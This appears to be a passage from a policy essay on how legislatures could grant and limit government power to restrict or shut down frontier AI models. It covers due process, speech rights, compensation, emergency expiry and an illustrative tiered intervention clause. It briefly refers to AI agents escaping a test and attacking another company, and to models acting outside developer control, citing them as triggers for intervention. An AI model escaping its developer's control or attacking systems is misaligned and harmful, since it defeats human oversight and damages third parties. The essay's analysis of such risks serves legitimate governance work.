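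A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it sufficient that the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and let it contest them afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In that case Defense Secretary Hegseth had formally found an "urgent national security interest", as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The two decisions can both stand because the courts applied different statutes, but they leave unclear how much evidence officials need before they can claim urgency. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still waiting in mid-November.

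An order under H.R. 9917 would probably pass this test if hundreds of agents were attacking another company at the time. Skipping the hearing would be much harder to defend if the incident had ended months earlier. Congress could write this distinction into the bill by requiring a day's notice unless the delay would defeat the order's purpose, much as Australia does for its stronger cyber powers.

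### Whether stopping a model restricts speech

Courts have not decided how far the First Amendment protects AI models. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably covers the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write and discuss them. They think it probably does not cover the weights, because those instruct a machine and express no idea to anyone. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about publishing encryption software, though it binds no court today.

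They also think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model, as an amplified form of their own speech. A developer could add that readers have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. A shutdown would take a writing tool and a source of information away from millions of people who had done nothing wrong. The government's best reply is that it is trying to stop conduct, such as breaking into computers, and not the expression of opinions.

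If a court accepts that reply, the government needs to show only that the order is substantially related to an important interest. If the court decides that officials are restricting particular content, such as instructions for making a weapon, the order must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which can include national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. An order blocking one capability would still be easier to justify as narrowly tailored than one closing the whole service.

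Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid expression before it happens. They can still uphold a licensing scheme if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. H.R. 9917 provides access to a court but does not meet the other conditions. Its definition of loss of control is open-ended, the Secretary may refuse a petition by not responding, and the bill does not assign the burden of proof.

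A ban on publishing AI research would face a stricter test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War, the test in a leading opinion was whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Officials would therefore find it easier to suspend a developer's service than to stop researchers from publishing how to build one.

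### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A developer would have a strong claim if officials took over running the company. During the Second World War the government took over a coal mine to avert a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court made the government pay for part of the mine's operating losses. An order to give another operator a copy of the weights might also be a taking, because the Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

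A shutdown is harder to classify, since the company keeps its weights but cannot use them. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A developer would point to the large sums it spent on training before it needed a licence. Mark and Scher accept that such investments may require compensation.

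The government would answer with *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), which held that Virginia did not have to pay owners for the value of cedar trees it ordered them to cut down because the trees carried a disease fatal to apple orchards. It could also cite a 2002 decision that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Most businesses that sued over pandemic closures lost. Under these precedents, the government would probably owe nothing for a brief, well-founded suspension, but the risk of owing compensation would grow with each month of an indefinite one.

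A developer that persuades a court to strike down an intervention may still be able to claim compensation for it. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court let landlords pursue a takings claim over the national ban on evictions during the pandemic, even though the Supreme Court had already found that the agency that imposed the ban had no power to do so. A developer could bring a similar claim, but it would have to file a second lawsuit in another court, which would probably take years.

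### European rights

European courts would assess most of these arguments using the proportionality test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property. A limit on either must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and be proportionate. To decide whether a measure is proportionate, a judge asks whether it can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the harm it causes is out of proportion to the benefit.

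This test could fix a flaw in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which sets the vaguest condition for the harshest measure. If the Commission withdrew a model because it could write attack code, the developer could ask why disabling that function was not enough. But the test still gives officials wide discretion. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule that required a broadcaster to let rivals use short extracts of its exclusive football coverage almost free of charge. The court stressed that public authorities may limit the freedom to conduct a business in many ways.

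The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, protects companies' property. Governments normally have to pay for property they take, but when they only control its use, they must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's, which depends partly on how long the control lasts. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), Stockholm had held permits to expropriate two properties, one for 23 years and the other for 8, without using them. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the owners could neither get the period shortened nor claim compensation. A developer could make the same complaint about a shutdown order with no expiry date and no procedure for lifting it.

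A British case is closer to the order against Fable 5. In 2009 the Treasury barred the country's financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck the order down in 2013 because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand and had not justified singling it out when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk. The bank then sued for damages, and the government settled.

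Compensation from the EU is harder to get, because an EU institution has to pay only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the claimant. The Court of Justice applied this test in *Bergaderm* (2000) when it rejected a claim by a sun lotion maker that had gone into liquidation after the Commission restricted one of the lotion's ingredients as a possible cause of cancer. An official's good-faith misjudgment of a new kind of model would seldom meet the test.

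### Evidence the company cannot see

In Bank Mellat's case, the Supreme Court held a closed session to read a lower court's secret judgment that the government had said was relevant, but found nothing in it that affected the result. In such sessions, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party's interests but generally cannot discuss the secret material with that party.

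American judges usually read classified evidence without showing it to the other side, and make the government disclose the rest. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule in 2014 to Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court gave Ralls the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. The government had an even weaker claim to secrecy in Anthropic's case, because it filed its whole record on the court's public docket.

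A judge working alone may be able to assess a report on a company's ownership, but would struggle to assess a jailbreak. The court could appoint an engineer with a security clearance to repeat the government's test. It could also let the developer's cleared employees see the evidence, so that the company learns exactly which flaw to fix while the public sees only a summary of its severity. Anthropic, for example, has held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Defense Department granted after 18 months of vetting.

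None of this helps if a statute bars courts from hearing the case. The Export Control Reform Act, one of the laws behind the June directive, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review of agency action. Lawfare notes, in discussing the Pentagon's designation, that constitutional claims survive such a bar unless Congress clearly excludes them, and so do claims that an official acted wholly outside the statute. A developer could therefore allege retaliation, but a court might not hear its simplest argument, that the evidence was weak. An AI statute should expressly let courts review the finding.

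### Ending an emergency

Legislatures have often tried to end emergencies, with poor results at the federal level. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, lists the three main safeguards that Congress enacted in 1976. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end it at any time by a resolution that did not need the president's signature, and Congress would regularly consider whether to end it.

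The Supreme Court removed the strongest safeguard in 1983 by ruling in *INS v. Chadha* that such resolutions were unconstitutional. As Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another*, Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an emergency over the president's veto. It voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

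The yearly expiry has failed because the president who uses the powers also decides whether to renew them. Diamond notes that Trump extended his energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. According to the Cato Institute, the 1976 reformers were appalled to find four emergencies in force, and there are now 50.

The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) described it, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Supporters had drafted another version by June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *ARTICLE ONE Act*). The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes a two-year limit on any emergency a president declares. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

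Several states limited their governors' emergency powers after the COVID-19 pandemic began. In Pennsylvania, legislators voted in 2020 to end the governor's emergency, but the state's supreme court held that their resolution needed his signature. In May 2021, voters amended the constitution so that an emergency lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and so that legislators can end one without the governor's consent. Legislators used that power within weeks. The same year, Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days.

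In April 2020, Michigan's legislators refused to extend the state of emergency past its time limit, so the governor relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. The state's supreme court struck down that law in October, and the legislature later repealed it. An expiry date in an AI statute could fail in the same way if officials could reissue the order under export law.

Kansas gave people affected by some emergency measures a hearing within 72 hours and a ruling within seven days. If the court missed its deadline, the challenger won. Under H.R. 9917 the government wins if no decision is made in time, as it does in the 24-hour review of a takeover under the Dodd-Frank Act. Neither default works well for a model that may be dangerous. The first could release a dangerous model because a judge was too busy to rule, and the second could let an official keep a harmless one offline by ignoring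 a petition. A missed deadline could instead turn a full shutdown into a narrower restriction, such as a block on the disputed capability.

Legislators are well placed to decide whether an emergency power should remain available, but a court could better judge whether one company has fixed its classifier. An order might expire after 14 days unless a judge renewed it, and officials would have to show that the danger continued, not merely that an incident had occurred. They should also have to present new evidence for each renewal, or a series of short orders could last as long as those for the Campbell coal plant.

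The order should state what the developer must demonstrate to restore each part of the service. After a jailbreak, trusted users might regain access once an independent tester confirmed that the known technique no longer worked. The public might regain access once a wider search had found no equally serious jailbreak. Officials could return to the previous stage if the repair failed. Access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned in roughly this sequence, but without published tests to meet. No developer can prove that nobody will ever find another jailbreak, so the order should not require perfect safety.

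### Who should pay for a mistaken stop

H.R. 9917 contains no compensation clause, so the developer would bear the cost of a mistaken order unless it won a takings claim. This gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, but it also lets officials ignore the cost of their mistakes. English food law and the American provisions on seized nuclear plants show that legislatures can grant emergency powers and still provide for compensation.

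A "mistaken" stop could mean one that proved unnecessary or one that the evidence never justified, and the cost of compensation depends heavily on which is meant. In the earlier example of 2,000 models, compensating the owners of all 99 safe models that officials stopped would cost about $20 billion. The stops would prevent far more than $20 billion in harm, but the agency would have to pay the compensation from its own budget, and the people it protected would never know they had been in danger. Officials would therefore probably stop too few models.

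A better rule would make the government compensate the developer in full if a court found that the evidence did not meet the trigger when officials acted, or that they kept the order in force after the evidence no longer supported it. English food law has a similar rule. A developer that had hidden test results or ignored a known flaw should get nothing.

An industry fund could cover part of the loss when a developer's safe model sets off a reasonable false alarm. In the example, a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a needless stop costing $0.2 billion, so full cover would cost about $10 million per model. The developer should still bear some of the loss, because full cover would give it less reason to avoid false alarms. Contributions to the fund should rise with revenue, because a flat fee would burden small companies most.

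## Closed lists, open discretion and mixed designs

Court review and compensation can correct an official's mistakes. The number of mistakes depends partly on whether legislators decide beforehand what counts as an emergency, or officials and judges decide once it has begun. Legal theorists treat this as a choice between rules and standards.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard much of its content afterwards. Rules therefore usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, both for judges and for people trying to work out what the law requires of them. Writing a rule is worth the effort if it applies to thousands of similar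 cases, but may not be if it covers something that happens once.

AI emergencies are rare and varied, which seems to favour a standard over a detailed trigger. Suppose Congress spends $40 million more on studying and drafting a detailed trigger than on a one-sentence standard, and each intervention then costs $3 million less in lawyers and expert witnesses. With five interventions in ten years, the trigger saves $15 million, less than half the extra $40 million spent on it.

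But developers also consult the law when nothing has gone wrong. If ten developers each make 20 decisions a year about training and release, and the detailed trigger saves $50,000 of legal advice on each decision, it saves another $100 million over the decade. That makes the trigger well worth writing. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out how it applies to them.

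The case for detailed triggers weakens when there are many kinds of emergency. If Congress needed a separate $40 million trigger for each of five kinds, the drafting would cost $200 million, more than the $115 million saved. Congress would do better to write detailed triggers for the dangers developers most often have to plan for, such as jailbreaks and stolen weights, and leave the rest to a standard. These sums leave out mistakes, which could matter more than legal fees. In the earlier example, one needless shutdown cost $200 million.

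Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A threshold of 10^26 computing operations is a simple rule, while the severity scale that Anthropic is drafting for jailbreaks would make a complicated one. A closed list can consist largely of standards. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control", but the bill does not define it, so a judge would have to decide most of its meaning after the event.

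### Investment, retaliation and the duty to act

A developer about to spend a billion dollars on training wants to know what could take the finished model off the market. In June, Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials did it across the industry. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the two sides for negotiating an end to the dispute in private, which left no clear guidance for the next company. With a published threshold, a developer could test its model against the threshold before release, and its lenders could estimate the risk of a recall.

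However, predictability depends on the wording, and a list can be as unclear as a standard. The list in H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, includes "another high-stakes context", which would give a lender little idea of what is covered. A standard can also become predictable if officials publish their decisions with reasons, but that takes a series of similar cases, which will build up slowly because emergencies are rare.

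A better argument for a list is that it protects companies against retaliation. An official who wants to punish a company for a lawsuit or a hostile interview has to point to a listed event, and lawsuits and interviews are not on the list. The Cato Institute fears that, without a list, any administration could use its powers against a developer it considers "too woke".

Officials can still stretch a list of triggers, as the Energy Department stretched section 202(c) to keep coal plants open. They can also choose among companies that all meet the same trigger. If every leading model has a serious jailbreak, a trigger based on jailbreaks would let an official act only against the developer that is suing the government. A list therefore works better with a duty to treat comparable models alike or explain why not. It also has to be the only basis for intervention, because an official who cannot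 satisfy it may otherwise use export law instead.

Lists can also counter forbearance. A legislature can order a regulator to act when a bank's capital falls below 2 per cent of its assets, but an order to act whenever the public interest requires it achieves little, because the regulator decides when that is. However, a list also gives an official who does not want to confront a popular company a new excuse for inaction, which is that the event isn't listed. If a listed event is hard to measure, the official can avoid the duty by never finding that it occurred. For AI, a duty to decide by a deadline and publish the reasons seems more realistic than a duty to shut something down.

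### Surprise, obsolescence and avoidance

Anthropic has drafted its own closed list. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if grave harm was both foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

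A model that could teach an amateur to make nerve gas might threaten as many people as a biological weapon would, yet on this account of the draft nobody could block it. It is unclear whether Anthropic meant to leave such cases out. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), on which the company based the draft, has four categories of "Enumerated Risk", while press accounts of the bill mention three sources.

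The best reply to this objection is to list effects instead of sources. Anthropic's harm threshold already excludes small dangers, so its list of sources can only exclude large ones. Without that list, though, an official could argue that a model giving poor investment advice might cause $1 billion in losses. Legislators could prevent this by counting only deaths, injuries and damage to physical property or computer systems.

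Obsolescence is a serious objection to triggers based on computing power or test scores, but a weaker one to triggers based on harm, since fifty deaths will mean the same thing in ten years. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* suggests keeping definitions current through a clause stating the law's purpose, periodic reviews, and a designated body with the information and expertise to make updates. LawAI was discussing which models a law should cover, but the same methods would suit triggers.

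Drug law shows how people evade closed lists and how governments can partly prevent it. The US Controlled Substances Act lists controlled drugs, and chemists have repeatedly altered molecules to produce similar drugs that aren't on the list. To avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, the Attorney General can temporarily add a new drug after 30 days' notice. In 2018 the government listed a whole family of fentanyl-like substances, so that a small change to the molecule would no longer be enough to avoid control. A legislature could define an AI danger broadly enough to include two models that are harmless separately but dangerous together. However, a 30-day wait would be far too long when responding to a jailbreak.

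Companies can also escape a broad standard by persuading the responsible official not to apply it. They may do so in private, whereas a developer that redesigns its model to stay just below a listed threshold leaves evidence that legislators can use to amend the list.

### Where companies, advocates and officials stand

Many parties to this debate want a process fixed in law, but they disagree about how tightly it should bind officials. Anthropic called for a "statutory process" in June, and its draft bill would bind officials very tightly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

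Anthropic would benefit from such limits, and the bill would almost certainly have prevented the June directive. The Next Web pointed out in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public when it first called for a blocking power that month. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order without going to a judge first.

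Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That sounds broader than the reported text, which also requires an imminent risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and rejects Cimino's defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic had said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz thinks this draft was not one.

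OpenAI's blueprint would limit CAISI to recommending safeguards and give officials no power to stop a release. It emphasises "adaptive institutions" that take on new responsibilities as they gain staff and expertise. This has some appeal when nobody knows which triggers will matter in three years, but the blueprint does not say what officials should do if a developer ignores a recommendation today, so they would presumably improvise, as they did in June.

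Advocacy groups that favour stronger regulation do not consistently support closed lists. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for "a rules-based approach" and says that penalties must not depend on "political whims". Yet it would allow a pause under the broad standard of "substantial risks to public safety". In Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of H.R. 9917, Connor Leahy of Control AI says that the government must be able to shut AIs down "when they threaten national security". Officials twice used much the same justification against Anthropic.

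The Cato Institute's proposals would restrict officials most. Its article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* calls for a threshold "as clear-cut and black-and-white as possible", approval by a judge, and the burden of proof on the government. It admits that strict safeguards for speech would slow the response to an incident. Another Cato article, *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, applies similar principles to state governors. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. A developer's own warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. The emergency would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it.

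That last condition is too strict to apply to every kind of order. In the first hours after agents escape from a test, the developer's warning may be the only evidence. That should be enough to make the developer keep its records and let inspectors in, but not to close the company.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that officials should have a shutdown power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion in time. He also expects developers to treat the legal minimum as "a false baseline of safety" and stop competing to exceed it. That objection applies mainly to safety duties, since a trigger for emergency orders need not define how safe a model should be. His argument about misuse and timing is harder to answer, because the Hugging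 Face attack was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But an emergency power might be useful against a danger that lasts for weeks, such as a jailbreak that the developer refuses to fix.

The Trump administration has rejected mandatory licensing while keeping its discretion. *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?* (Brown, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who objected that without clear criteria for a "covered frontier model" the June executive order "gives the executive a great deal of discretion". Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. The official was in effect defending a broad power kept in reserve for companies that will not cooperate.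 That defence would be more persuasive if the law required officials to show that they had asked, as Australia's does by allowing intervention only when a company is unwilling or unable to act.

Congress has not yet chosen among these designs. Besides the House bills and Anthropic's draft, Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

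### Five designs

Legislators can also combine lists with discretion. The table compares five designs. Its ratings are judgements, because no country has tried the designs side by side.

| Design | Speed | Unforeseen events | Resistance to abuse | Ease of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | High for listed events | Not covered | High if the terms are precise | High: did the event happen? |
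| List with a catch-all clause | High | Mostly covered | Medium, depending on how courts read the last item | Medium |
| List that an agency may amend | High for listed events, low for new ones | Covered after a delay | Medium: the agency might add an item aimed at one company | Medium: courts can review both the amendment and the finding |
| Broad standard with published guidance | High | Covered | Low | Low |
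| Tiered scheme | High for mild orders, lower for severe ones | Covered for mild orders only | Low for mild orders, high for severe ones | High for severe orders |

Suppose a list covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and an update then causes a popular chatbot to recommend a dangerous combination of common medicines. This fits none of the listed categories, because nobody is attacking anyone and the model is answering questions as usual. Most developers would fix the fault at once, but this one disputes the evidence.

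Under a closed list, officials would have to persuade the developer or wait for Congress. A catch-all clause would let them act the same day, but the developer could argue that bad medical advice is nothing like a weapon. Courts often read the last, general item on a list in the light of the items before it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law against destroying records and documents. The catch-all in section 202(c), "other causes", was also not enough to uphold the Campbell order.

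If an agency could amend the list, it could add dangerous medical advice. American agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause, but they still have to write the amendment and be ready to defend it, which may take days or weeks. The amendment would be easier to defend in court than guidance. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they still respect an agency's express power to define the statute's terms.

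A broad standard, such as "serious danger to the public", would clearly cover the chatbot, but officials could also use it against one that had only annoyed the president. Developers could learn from published guidance how officials expected to use the power, but guidance generally does not bind courts, and officials can rewrite it quickly. Loose talk of emergencies makes the problem worse. After Senator Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on 2 December, the Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* warned that such claims could make people less ready to believe in a real emergency.

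In a tiered scheme, officials could make the developer block medical answers that day on fairly weak grounds but could not close the whole service, which is roughly the right result here. H.R. 9917 also has graduated orders, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, but it is not tiered in this sense, because a single finding by one official makes every order available. After that finding, the only limit on ordering a full shutdown instead of an account suspension is that the order must be proportionate.

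### A clause for a tiered scheme

The author wrote the following clause as an illustration, and it is not from any bill. "The Agency" is a technical body with its own testers, and "the Secretary" is the minister responsible for the Agency.

> **Intervention in frontier models (author's illustration)**
>
> 1. **Inspection.** If the Agency has reasonable grounds to suspect that a frontier model could cause grave harm, it may order the developer to preserve weights and records, supply information and allow testing.
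> 2. **Restriction.** If the Agency's Director and the Secretary both find substantial evidence of a listed danger, or of any other material risk of grave harm, they may order the developer to disable a capability, limit access or pause a training run.
> 3. **Suspension.** The Secretary may suspend a model only if the Director certifies a listed danger, a restriction would not be enough and a judge approves. If waiting would defeat the order's purpose, the judge may instead decide within 48 hours after the order takes effect.
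> 4. **The listed dangers** are that (a) the model gives substantial help, not available elsewhere, towards an attack likely to cause grave harm; (b) the model is acting outside its developer's control and outside any test environment; or (c) someone has taken its weights without permission, or is about to.
> 5. **Grave harm** means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or computer systems.
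> 6. An order must state its evidence and explain any difference in how comparable models are treated. It lapses after 14 days unless a judge finds that the danger continues.
> 7. If the Director certifies a listed danger and the Secretary issues no order within three days, the Secretary must give Congress written reasons.
> 8. No official may use another law to restrict a frontier model because of a danger this clause covers.

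One body can order an inspection on suspicion, a restriction requires two signatures, and a suspension also requires a judge's approval. The catch-all, "any other material risk of grave harm", appears in paragraph 2 but not in paragraph 3. Officials could therefore use it to block the chatbot's medical answers if the advice threatened enough people, but not to close the service. In an event such as the Hugging Face attack, they could demand the developer's logs once they had grounds for suspicion. If agents were still loose, danger (b) would justify a suspension without proof that 50 people might die.

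### Stretching the clause and slipping past it

An official who wanted to misuse this clause would probably start with paragraph 2. "Limit access" could mean barring all foreign nationals, as in June, and a developer that cannot check its users' nationality would have to withdraw the model from everyone. The official would then have suspended the model without going to a judge. Congress could prevent this by adding that any order counts as a suspension if the developer cannot reasonably comply without withdrawing the model.

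Inspections could be abused less visibly. An agency could easily claim suspicion, then use inspections to keep a disfavoured company busy with demands for records or to learn its trade secrets before a contract negotiation. The agency would need a judge's approval to continue an order beyond 14 days, but it could issue a new one based on a slightly different suspicion. It would help to limit how many inspections a company must undergo in a year without a judge's approval, and to ban the agency from passing the results to officials who buy AI.

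The word "material" in paragraph 2 also gives officials discretion. Directors could disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of killing 50 people is material. Paragraph 8 is weak in a different way because it depends on the official's reason. An official determined to use export law could say that the concern was military intelligence rather than a cyberattack. The clause would need something like the FRONTIER Act's provision for challenging the stated reason.

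Developers could also evade it. A developer whose model helped attackers could say that the same help was available elsewhere, as Anthropic did in June. If every leading model gave that help, danger (a) would never arise for any of them. Officials could still restrict the models under the catch-all in paragraph 2, but they could not suspend one. Congress could instead let officials ignore help from other frontier models, provided they took the same action against all of them.

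A developer could also run an experiment in what it called a "test environment", even if the agents in it had access to the internet. A better definition would depend on what the agents can reach rather than on the company's label. Or the developer could test very little, which would leave officials with nothing to certify. Paragraph 1 partly addresses this by letting the Agency run its own tests, but the Agency first needs a reason for suspicion, and it is less likely to have one if the company hasn't looked for problems. Another part of the statute would have to require routine testing.

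The clause might not cover a small company that adapts a published model, because the company may not count as a frontier developer. An insolvent developer with a safe model would also meet none of the conditions. Adding insolvency to the listed dangers would not help the hospitals that relied on the model, because the clause only allows orders that make a company stop, restrict or disclose something, not orders to keep a model running.
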